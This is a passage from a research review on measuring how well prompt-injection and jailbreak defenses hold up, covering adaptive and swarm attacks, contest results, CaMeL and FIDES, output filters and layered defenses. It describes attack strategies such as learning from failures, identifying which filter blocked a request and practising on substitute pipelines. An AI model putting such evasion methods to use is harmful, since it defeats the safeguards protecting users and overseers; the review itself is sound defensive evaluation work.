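The contest also shows that a defense can be broken even when few submissions succeed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so successes were nearly 30 times rarer but still occurred. These rates are rough because contestants differed greatly in skill and effort. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was higher with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%), which probably reflects who was trying more than the effect of the defense.

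According to the paper, contestants beat every challenge, but its results list a success rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 in one scenario. The difference could be due to rounding or to the contest's stricter rule that an attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's task.

### What to compare a broken defense with

A few months before this study, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defenses on agents built from two small open models (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, 2025). The defenses included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of the untrusted text and additional training. The team optimized a string of text against each defense and added it to the planted instruction. Every defense then failed in more than half of the 100 test cases.

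One detector, a small model trained to recognize injections, flagged 61% of the original attacks on both agents, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on one agent and 10% on the other.

Zhan and colleagues point out that the adaptive attacks succeeded more often against the defended agents than the original attacks had against undefended ones. For the agent based on Llama 3, the original attacks succeeded in 9% of cases without any defense. The attack changed along with the defense, so this comparison does not show that the defenses made the agents more vulnerable. When the search attack stayed the same, as in the table above, Spotlighting lowered its success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro by one percentage point and PIGuard lowered it by 29.

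### Learning from failed attempts

An attacker with many tries has an advantage even without learning from them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at ICML, separated the effect of repeated tries from the effect of learning. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers its earlier attempts and the responses to them, while the defender starts afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 battles.

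In the first round, the attack success rate was 0% against Claude and GPT and 1% against Gemini, so a developer who tested each scenario only once would have reported almost perfect security. By round 15, attackers had won 7.9% of battles against Claude, 9.5% against GPT and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

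The researchers then took away the attacker's memory in three of the scenarios but still allowed it 15 attempts. The attacker won 13 of 36 battles with its memory and none without it. The sample is small, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Because the attacker never won without memory in these scenarios, the formula for independent tries would have predicted no success however many attempts it made.

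Memory also helped the defender. In another small experiment, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could see the earlier rounds. This protection works only if the attacker stays in one conversation, and an attacker who can open a new one has little reason to stay.

### Teams of attacking agents

The strongest automated attack so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work on each scenario in eight teams. The agents could share notes and look up the best attempts so far. Each agent had 20 tries, for a total of 320 queries per scenario. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that people would have to tailor adaptive attacks by hand, but these agents do at least part of the tailoring.

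The test had 100 synthetic scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and text planted in the booking system's reply gets the agent to record blood pressure readings in a health app. The agent counted as resisting if none of the attempts got it to take the planted action.

Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted attacks in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and in 66% at the full 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 34% to 10% over the same range. Three open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) resisted in 1% of scenarios at 320 queries.

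These figures are for attacks by Gemini 4 Argon. Weaker attackers did much worse. At 150 queries, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% to 77% of scenarios when any of three Flash models attacked it, compared with 34% when Argon did. Argon resisted the Flash models in essentially every scenario.

Attackers also improved by carrying lessons from one scenario to the next. In most runs, the agents worked from a fixed list of strategies. When Argon started with an empty list and could add each new success to it, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance at 150 queries fell to 5%. The team didn't report this variation with Argon as the defender, so Argon's resistance rates of 87% and 66% may overstate how well it would resist attackers who share what works.

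Two features of the test make the results look worse than they would be for a finished product. First, Kurakin and colleagues ran the Gemini models without safety classifiers or the other external defenses that Google uses against prompt injection. Second, they deliberately made the planted actions harmless, to test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source separately from whether it recognizes a dangerous action. A model that agrees to log a blood pressure reading might still refuse to send out a password. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into a harmful action. This is plausible, but their test did not require attackers to do so.

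They also ran a smaller test with Google's external defenses switched on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Within 25 queries, agents running on GLM-5.3 broke 6 of them against Gemini 3.6 Flash. In the main test, the same attacker had defeated the same model in about 89% of scenarios within 150 queries. The query limit, the scenarios and the attackers' goals also differed between the two tests, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the external defenses.

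### Why the original tests misled

Most of the original tests used a fixed set of attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) describes such a set as measuring robustness to "a frozen distribution". The attacks worked against some model when they were collected, and they may fail against a new system only because they were made for another one.

Jain and colleagues measured this effect by replaying 62 successful attack sequences. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the model each sequence had originally beaten and 12% of the time against the other two models, although each of the three was vulnerable to attacks developed against it. Some developers also train their models on attacks much like those in the public benchmarks, which may lower the attack success rates measured there. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest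 to break with new attacks.

Other failures went unnoticed because evaluations allowed too few queries. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues typically needed between 13 and 110 queries for its first success, depending on the model and the defense. A determined attacker can easily make that many queries, but a benchmark that tries each attack once allows only one.

Some developers did run attacks that learn, but they used generic ones. Zhan and colleagues found that attacks tailored to a defense can succeed far more often. A perplexity filter blocks text that looks like gibberish, as optimized strings often do. Against this filter on one agent, strings optimized without regard to it succeeded in 24% of cases, while strings optimized to read more naturally succeeded in 76%. Against paraphrasing on the other agent, generic strings succeeded in 8% of cases and strings designed to survive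 paraphrasing in 54%. Knowledge of the defense can also help an attacker who already succeeds often. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases without information about the defense and 95% with a full description.

All of these mistakes lower the measured attack success rate. If a safety case cites a rate from a fixed list, one attempt per scenario or an unmodified attack from the literature, reviewers should treat that rate as a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve.

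### Do the researchers' attackers have unrealistic advantages?

Some of these attacks assume more access than a real attacker would probably have. Zhan and colleagues assumed white-box access to both the agent and its defenses, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack the detector's confidence score, which developers would have no reason to reveal in practice. Contest conditions can also favor attackers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants saw the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The researchers call these conditions more permissive than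 typical real ones and say that the results do not indicate how often attacks happen in practice.

An attacker who cannot practice on the target, or on something very similar, faces a real obstacle. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An attacker who could query GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time, and more often with repeated attempts.

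White-box access wasn't the decisive advantage, though, which weakens the objection. Against the open model Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues succeeded 24% of the time with a gradient attack that needed the model's internals, and 45% of the time with an attack that needed only its responses. The contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues didn't know which defenses they faced. An attacker can also often practice on a commercial agent by opening an account, although the developer may notice and close it.

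At least one attack has also succeeded against a working system. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections and used it to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practice in, but incomplete knowledge of the underlying model and software. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The stakes were low. The simulation helped considerably, but a serious attacker might also build one.

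The objection is a good reason to expect far lower success rates in ordinary use than in these studies, but it doesn't justify returning to the original near-zero figures, which came from tests with almost no adaptation. If a developer wants to argue that attackers will lack the necessary access, the safety case should state this as a separate claim with its own evidence, because it may stop being true if someone leaks the design or releases a similar model.

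### Do newer models solve the problem?

Most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are harder to attack. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked the finished model in scenarios modeled on the contest by Dziemian and colleagues, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. Wallace and colleagues note that real attackers would succeed less often, because the test left out OpenAI's system-level protections. None of the human attacks in the contest's dataset worked against GPT-5.6. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from the contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

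The contest results are the weakest part of this evidence because the attacks, though new when people wrote them, were a fixed set when replayed against later models. The test with GPT-Red is better because the attacker could adapt, although GPT-5.6 had trained against the same attacker. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on harder material they had kept out of training, including GPT-Red's most successful attacks and entirely new kinds of task. Its resistance on that material ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

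*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings on, against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Both models leaked every secret, GPT-5.4 within ten rounds and Claude after a longer attack. Every defense in the study that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a simple program that checked responses before delivery let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks.

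The gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon suggests real progress in resisting injections, but better models are also better attackers. If Kurakin and colleagues had used only Flash models to attack Argon, they would have recorded almost no successful injections in 150 queries. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios. A safety case that reports an attack success rate should therefore name the attacking model, and the developer should repeat the test whenever a much stronger attacker becomes available.

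## Worst-case and average-case claims

An attack success rate is evidence about how often attacks succeed. It may not be evidence about the best possible attack, so a safety case has to treat these as separate claims.

### Definitions

Let A be the set of attacks that a safety case considers, and let p(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds. An attack here means everything the attacker does, including retries, so p(a) already reflects the attack budget. The worst-case success probability is the highest that any permitted attack achieves:

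worst case = max p(a), over all attacks a in A

For the average case, one also needs a distribution D, which gives the probability D(a) that an attacker uses attack a. The average-case success probability is the expected value:

average case = Σ D(a) · p(a), summed over all attacks a in A

A defense has worst-case robustness if the maximum success rate across attacks is low, and average-case robustness if the expected success rate is low. The average can be far below the maximum. An average-case claim is also partly a claim about what attackers know, because their knowledge affects which attacks they choose. Suppose there are a million possible attacks, of which one always works and the rest never do. If attackers choose at random, the average success rate is one in a million and the maximum is 100%. If half of the attackers then learn which attack works, the average rises to about 50% with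 no change to the defense.

A successful red-team attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad. Finding no successful attack doesn't rule one out, because the measured attack success rate estimates only the average over the attacks the red team chose.

### Why cryptography can make worst-case claims

Cryptographers usually state security as a limit on the chance of success of any attacker with a given amount of computing power. In one common form, a scheme is secure if no attacker who computes for at most t steps succeeds with probability greater than ε. The definition doesn't list methods of attack, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

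The limit on computation is necessary because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values. An attacker who tries 2^80 of them, about a trillion trillion, finds the right one with probability 2^80 ÷ 2^128 = 2^−48, or roughly one in 280 trillion. So even good encryption only lowers the attacker's chance of success. It is reassuring because that chance is tiny and is supposed to stay tiny for every attacker with the same computing budget, however clever.

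For many schemes, the support for such a claim is a proof called a reduction. It shows how to turn any successful attack on the scheme into an efficient solution to a well-studied problem, such as factoring very large numbers. The scheme is then as secure as the problem is hard. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but mathematicians have tried to solve them for decades. (Other schemes, including the most widely used ciphers, have no such proof and rely on long public scrutiny.)

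No comparable bound is known for the behavior of a language model. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) explains why one is difficult even to state. Cryptographers can define exactly what it means to recover a secret message, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. The attack also has no natural limit, since a jailbreak can be any text of any length, spread over any number of messages. By contrast, researchers studying image classifiers typically allowed the attacker to change each pixel by only a small amount, such as 8 steps on a scale of 255. This limit was artificial, but it made the problem precise, and some defenses came with mathematical guarantees against attacks within it.

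Existing defenses also provide little basis for a security proof. Developers train models on known attacks, add classifiers or randomly alter the input. Rando and colleagues argue that none of these methods produces a system whose security researchers can formally analyze. Nobody has shown that jailbreaking a model would require solving a hard mathematical problem.

Rando and colleagues also discuss a more optimistic view, that jailbreaks are in one way easier to prevent than attacks that use altered images. An image classifier has to label guacamole "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, while a language model could refuse to explain how to build explosives whatever the context. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. In early 2025, they thought developers might be making progress on average-case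 robustness but had "barely improved" worst-case robustness. Models have become much harder to attack since then, but agent swarms eventually succeeded in a third of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, which suggests that the gap between average-case and worst-case robustness remains.

### Does a lower rate give any assurance?

If the worst case is all that matters, a defense that merely makes attacks fail more often is worth very little. The argument has four premises:

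1. Some successful attack remains.
2. A motivated attacker can afford to find it.
3. One success is enough for serious harm.
4. The attacker can repeat the success or share it with others.

Researchers who build defenses with formal guarantees come closest to endorsing the whole argument. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) argues that critical uses of AI agents, such as in banking and medicine, require guarantees that don't depend on how a model responds. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that relying entirely on defenses without such guarantees is "not an option" in security-critical applications. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an essay from the US policy group ARI, takes the opposing view, arguing that security has never meant perfect protection.

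Few people dispute the first premise for general-purpose models. ARI accepts it outright, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. But the evidence is a long record of broken defenses, so applying the premise to a defense that nobody has broken yet is an inference. The premise can also be false for a restricted set of attacks, and the designs discussed below try to make it so.

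ARI disagrees mainly with the second premise. Its essay describes the aim of security as making attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that adversaries give up or fail. Breaking a window to rob a house is easy, for example, but a burglar who does it repeatedly has to deal with alarms, cameras and the police. Whether this works for AI depends on how much effort, money and risk an attack involves, which varies a great deal. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an automated attacker only six rounds of revision for each planted instruction. The attacker could see whether its attempts succeeded but knew nothing about the defense. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard filter, it succeeded in 28.0% of test cases, compared with 0% for a fixed attack. With the same filter on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in only 4.6%. The premise is plausible for the older, weaker model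 but needs separate evidence for stronger models.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the harm. The premise is false for most everyday misuse, but ARI accepts it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where it says a single successful attack "could cause mass harm". Rando and colleagues likewise expect rare successes to matter more as models become more capable.

As for the fourth, a jailbreak is easy to copy, but it may not work for long. Rando and colleagues note that developers often patch their models as soon as someone reports a new attack. A prompt injection has to work in circumstances the attacker doesn't control, so Ma and colleagues scored each planted text by how many different user requests it could hijack.

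The argument needs only one of the last two premises. If one success does serious harm, the attacker has no reason to repeat it, and if each success does a little harm, repetition can make the total serious. The premises describe a motivated attacker, though, and a defense that stops only casual attackers still prevents some harm. The argument therefore rules out using a low attack success rate to support a worst-case claim, but not using it as evidence for an average-case one.

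Rando and colleagues say that developers increasingly combine several defenses and keep the details secret. In their view, this has clearly protected users but also makes rigorous outside testing harder, so average-case claims may overstate the gain in safety.

### Three kinds of harm

The first case is mass, low-value abuse, such as using a model to write fraudulent emails. Suppose that people make a million such requests a week and a new defense cuts the success rate from 10% to 1%. If nothing else changes, successful requests fall from 100,000 to 10,000, and the harm falls roughly in proportion. The third premise fails here, so the average-case rate is the right thing to measure. But that rate can change. If 2% of the requests start using a shared jailbreak that always works, the total rises to about 30,000. If the spammers instead make ten times as many requests, the total returns to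 100,000, although each success takes ten times as many tries as before the defense. The developer can defend a claim of reduced harm as long as it keeps measuring.

An email agent with access to private data fits the four premises more closely. If an injected email gets the agent to forward one confidential document, no later improvement in the defense will undo the leak. If each malicious email independently has a 0.1% chance of working, an attacker who sends a different one every day for a year has a 31% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who sends one email to each of 10,000 users can expect about ten. An attacker who can practice on an identical agent will have a higher success rate than either.

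The average also hides differences in risk between users. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left to the agent. In the GPT-4o-mini test with PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user's request spelled out the action and its details. It succeeded in 54.2% when the user let outside content determine the action, for example by telling the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The higher figure comes from only 24 cases, but the direction makes sense, because an agent told to take instructions from a document has trouble telling which ones don't belong there. The overall rate of 28.0% therefore understates the risk for users who delegate freely.

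A long harmful project that needs hundreds of answers is harder to classify. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 200 questions and each attempt succeeds with probability 10%. Getting all of them takes about 2,000 attempts, and the roughly 1,800 failures give the developer many chances to notice the attack. Some questions may also stay blocked whatever the attacker tries. If each question independently has a 1% chance of this, the probability of getting all 200 answers is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The attacker might find the missing answers elsewhere. Even so, the third premise is clearly false here, because one success achieves almost nothing.

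A universal jailbreak changes this, because the attacker needs to find it only once and might then get the 200 answers in little more than 200 attempts. But a jailbreak that only just passed the FAR.AI team's 75% threshold for "universal" could leave nearly 50 of the 200 questions unanswered. For this kind of harm, a safety case should report how hard it is to find a reusable method and how completely the best one works, because the success rate of individual attempts could fall a long way without affecting either.

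### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some defenses against prompt injection restrict what planted text can influence, so a whole class of attacks fails whatever the text says. This protection doesn't depend on how often the model resists.

CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one language model makes the decisions and never reads untrusted text, while another reads the untrusted text and can't take any actions.

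1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request. From it, the model writes a short program: find the plumber's latest invoice, look up the landlord in the address book, and send the invoice to that address.
2. An ordinary piece of software runs the program. The invoice passes through as a named value, like x in algebra, and the privileged model never sees its contents.
3. If a step requires someone to read the invoice, for example to find the amount due, a "quarantined" model does so. It can return a value, but it has no tools, so it can't send anything.
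4. The software keeps track of where each value came from. Before every action, it checks the values against a security policy, such as a rule that documents may go only to addresses from the user's own address book.

If the invoice contains hidden instructions to send the user's bank statements to a stranger, the instructions have no effect, because the agent wrote the program before anything read the invoice and the program has no such step. The attacker may still be able to corrupt a value. If the program had to take the landlord's address from an email, the quarantined model might return the wrong address, and then only the policy check in the last step would stop the program from sending the document there.

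FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. It uses information-flow control, an older computer security technique in which every piece of data carries one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source, so anything that draws on untrusted text is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

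Suppose the user asks FIDES to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The emails arrive labeled "untrusted", so the software puts their text into hidden variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model asks an isolated model to summarize the emails, and the summary goes into another hidden variable. The planning model then asks to send that variable to the colleague. Before sending it, the software can check that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send and that the colleague is allowed to read the contents. An instruction planted in one of the emails might therefore corrupt the summary, but it can't add a recipient.

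Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, the planning model in FIDES may open a hidden variable if it has to. From then on, the software treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions. FIDES also offers a compromise for tasks like adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one. The isolated model can answer a question with only yes or no, and the policy may let the planning model see that answer, because a single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

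Both designs support a worst-case claim. The permitted set A contains every text an attacker could place in an untrusted source, and for each one, the probability of an action that violates the policy is zero. The claim holds only if the labels, the policy and the software are correct, but it doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

### The cost in completed tasks

The drawback is that the agent can do less. Costa and colleagues ran several designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and measured the share of ordinary tasks each completed without an attack.

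| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average over the four settings, task completion falls from about 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of the loss occurs because the underlying model handles hidden variables poorly, and this part should shrink as models improve. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. The rest is harder to remove, because in about 44% of the banking tasks the right action depends on something the agent has to read first, such as a bill, and the design is meant to keep untrusted text from influencing such decisions.

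Reports conflict on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with "comparable task performance" while eliminating nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. Two later tests found much larger losses. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.2 completed 36.5% of tasks under CaMeL's strict mode, compared with 86.5% without a defense. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defenses overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Differences in models and settings may explain part of the conflict. The strict mode is deliberately cautious, and Choi and colleagues extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer. A developer should measure the loss on its own tasks. Ma and colleagues cite a test on another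 benchmark in which CaMeL allowed no attacks but completed no tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind FIDES, think these comparisons are unfair. Many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, so an undefended agent that completes 84% of its tasks relies on a lot of human help. An agent with labels needs to ask only when an action fails the policy check. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. A new version that tells the planning model about the policies in advance reached 59.1%.

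This is a good point about agents that would otherwise ask for permission constantly, but it depends on people approving the right things. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests lead people to approve without thinking. Choi and colleagues tricked three commercial coding agents into accepting malicious code from a stranger. The agents asked for approval, but their explanations to the user relied on the attacker's false data and made the change look safe.

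### What the designs assume and leave open

CaMeL and FIDES assume that the user is honest, so they do not protect against jailbreaks. They also assume that the agent's tools and planning model can be trusted, though the planning model can misinterpret a request even when there is no attacker.

Someone has to label the data correctly, which is harder in practice than in a benchmark. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That is a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but no developer knows in advance where attackers will hide their text. They suggest that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a classifier has checked it for injections. The guarantee would then be only as good as the classifier, and the developer would again have to measure attack success rates.

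The policies also have to be right for each application. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their second benchmark because it would have needed extensive new policies for every setting. Even then, a policy stops only the actions it forbids. With checks switched on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successful attacks on FIDES, which Costa and colleagues examined and excluded. The kinds of case they excluded included attacks that only altered text, and messages that the policy allowed. This is fair as a test of the policy, but a falsified summary may still harm a user who acts on it, even if no rule was broken.

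Information can also leak without anyone copying it. If an agent sends a message only when a medical test is positive, someone who sees whether it sent the message learns the result. FIDES tracks the direct movement of data and doesn't prevent this kind of inference. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee that would prevent it, but judged it too restrictive to be practical.

Finally, the software may not match the design. The attacks that Choi and colleagues studied pass off false data as trustworthy instead of giving instructions, for example by making a stranger's comment appear to come from a project's maintainer. Against GPT-5.2 with no added defense, these attacks succeeded in 49.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary injections. CaMeL's strict mode stopped all 108 of them, but its normal mode let 23.1% through. Choi and colleagues traced these failures to a programming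 error that made the software lose track of where a value came from when the quarantined model extracted it. A proof about the design would not have revealed the error. Developers can fix such a bug permanently, which is seldom possible with a model's susceptibility to persuasion, but a safety case that claims an attack success probability of zero still needs tests of the actual software.

### A filter that leaked nothing

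The output filter mentioned earlier, from the April 2026 study *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, is a simpler example of a defense outside the model. The researchers turned off Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety filters and gave it a hidden prompt containing three secrets, including an access token. A second copy of Gemini made ten attempts per round to extract them, for up to 500 rounds, and revised its approach as it went.

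Defenses that relied on the model held for a while and then failed suddenly. Written rules against revealing credentials failed in round 49, special markers around the user's text in round 84, and an explicit ranking of instructions by priority in round 247. The last of these to fail repeated the security rules before and after the other instructions, and it failed in round 277, after fewer than 3,000 attacks. Screening the user's messages, partly with fixed rules and partly with another model, failed soonest, in round 39. The filter, which blocked any response containing text from the hidden prompt, withstood all 15,000 attacks.

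The total is slightly unclear because the study also describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000. Most of its authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's products. Neither point casts much doubt on the main result, which is almost true by construction, since a program that blocks every response containing a certain string will not let that string through, whatever the attacker writes.

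This result covers few kinds of attack. The researchers scored leaks by searching for the exact text of the secrets and the prompt, and the filter worked in much the same way. A response that spelled out the token letter by letter or put it into a simple code could have passed the filter and escaped the scoring. Rando and colleagues had warned a year earlier that a filter that resembles the judge can get a near-perfect score without being effective where the judge fails. The researchers acknowledge that the filter and the scoring both miss paraphrased and encoded secrets, and they did not test attacks that build up over several messages.

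The task was also unusually easy to check because the developer knew exactly which strings had to stay hidden, whereas nobody can list every sentence that would help someone build a weapon. When the researchers combined every defense except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but the scores were too low for any of them to have included a complete secret. So the defenses that failed individually did considerably better together, at least over that number of attempts. The study's most reliable advice is to keep secrets out of prompts, since a model can't reveal a password it has never seen.

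## Whether layers of defense multiply

According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release, so that the failure of one does less damage. Engineers call this defense in depth and often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defends the approach on the ground that no single technique guarantees enough safety.

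Suppose that an input filter, the model's refusal training and an output filter each let through 10% of attacks. If the three layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general version of this calculation, which multiplies the miss rates of all the layers, and states the same condition.

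### Independence and correlated failure

Two layers fail independently if an attack that passes one is no more likely than average to pass the other. If it is more likely, their failures are correlated.

Suppose each of three layers lets through 10% of attacks, but half of these (5% of all attacks) exploit a weakness that all three layers share, such as poor understanding of a rare language. These attacks pass every layer, so the combined rate is at least 5%, 50 times the 0.1% estimate from multiplying the three rates. More layers with the same weakness would not bring it below 5%. If attackers learn about the weakness and stop trying anything else, the rate could approach 100%.

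Correlation can also arise without a shared flaw, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Let p₁(a) and p₂(a) be the probabilities that attack a gets past each of two layers. Even if chance affects the layers separately, the combined rate across all attacks is

average of p₁(a) · p₂(a) = (average of p₁) · (average of p₂) + covariance of p₁ and p₂

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one layer to catch tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 10% of attacks are well disguised, and each of three layers misses 82% of these and 2% of the rest. Each layer's overall miss rate is again 10%, but the combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.82³ + 0.9 × 0.02³, or about 5.5%.

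Software engineers have known for decades that separately written programs can fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs that different people had written to the same specification would fail on different inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Defenses built from the same language model may have even more in common.

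### Solving one layer at a time

Even independent layers may offer much less protection than multiplication suggests if attackers can learn from their failures. Suppose again that each of three layers lets through one attempt in ten. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who can see which layer blocked each attempt, and can keep whatever got past one layer while working on the next, needs only about 30, ten for each layer. Adding a fourth layer would raise the first attacker's average to about 10,000 tries but the second's to only about 40.

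*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team that included researchers at FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this idea by putting an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, an open model. For both filters, the team used Gemma 2, a small general-purpose model, prompted with instructions and a few examples. This worked better than several models that companies had released specifically as filters. The test favored the defense because the team let the filters block 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be acceptable in most products.

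A standard attack that rephrases requests persuasively failed on every request in a set chosen to be unambiguously harmful, with 40 attempts at each. The team then found ways past the input filter, the model and the output filter in separate stages and combined them. This staged attack succeeded on 71% of the requests against the same defenses.

The staged attacker could see which layer had blocked each attempt, but still needed far more than 30 tries. The search took roughly 50,000 rounds across all its runs and about 500 hours on a high-end processor. The parts of the attack also interfered with each other, so a layer the attacker had already beaten sometimes blocked it again. The 71% came from the best of four combinations.

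To simulate an attacker without that feedback, the team developed an attack on a substitute pipeline, built from a different model, and then used it on the original. It succeeded on 33% of requests. This took only 15 hours of processor time and 40 attempts per request on the target, which a developer would be less likely to notice. The team did use some feedback from the target's individual layers to choose the most promising attacks. McKenzie and colleagues also expect this version to fail against output filters that check an answer while the model is writing it, as Anthropic's do.

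They recommend making refusals from every layer look the same, and running every layer even after one has blocked a request, so that response times don't show which layer blocked it. Claude Opus 4 did reveal which layer had blocked a request, and attackers could work it out for GPT-5. The team found vulnerabilities in both by attacking their layers separately. They also advise developers to keep their filters, and similar ones, away from attackers. Training the filters on private data would make a substitute pipeline less useful for practice.

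### How much real layers overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions fail together. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that they should have blocked. Multiplying their miss rates gives an expected 1.1% of actions getting past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the expected 1.4%.

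Yang expresses such results as the number of independent layers that would have the same combined miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(combined miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

For the two judges, this is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. The rules and one judge together were worth about two layers. Using judges from different companies made little difference. An OpenAI judge and a DeepSeek judge together were also worth only about 1.3 layers.

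This suggests combining different kinds of check, but nobody was trying to evade the checks in Yang's experiment. Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in an area they had not been designed for, which included cloud services. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's total misses by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Yang also detected no correlation between the failures of the rules and those of the judges, but had too little data to establish that they fail independently.

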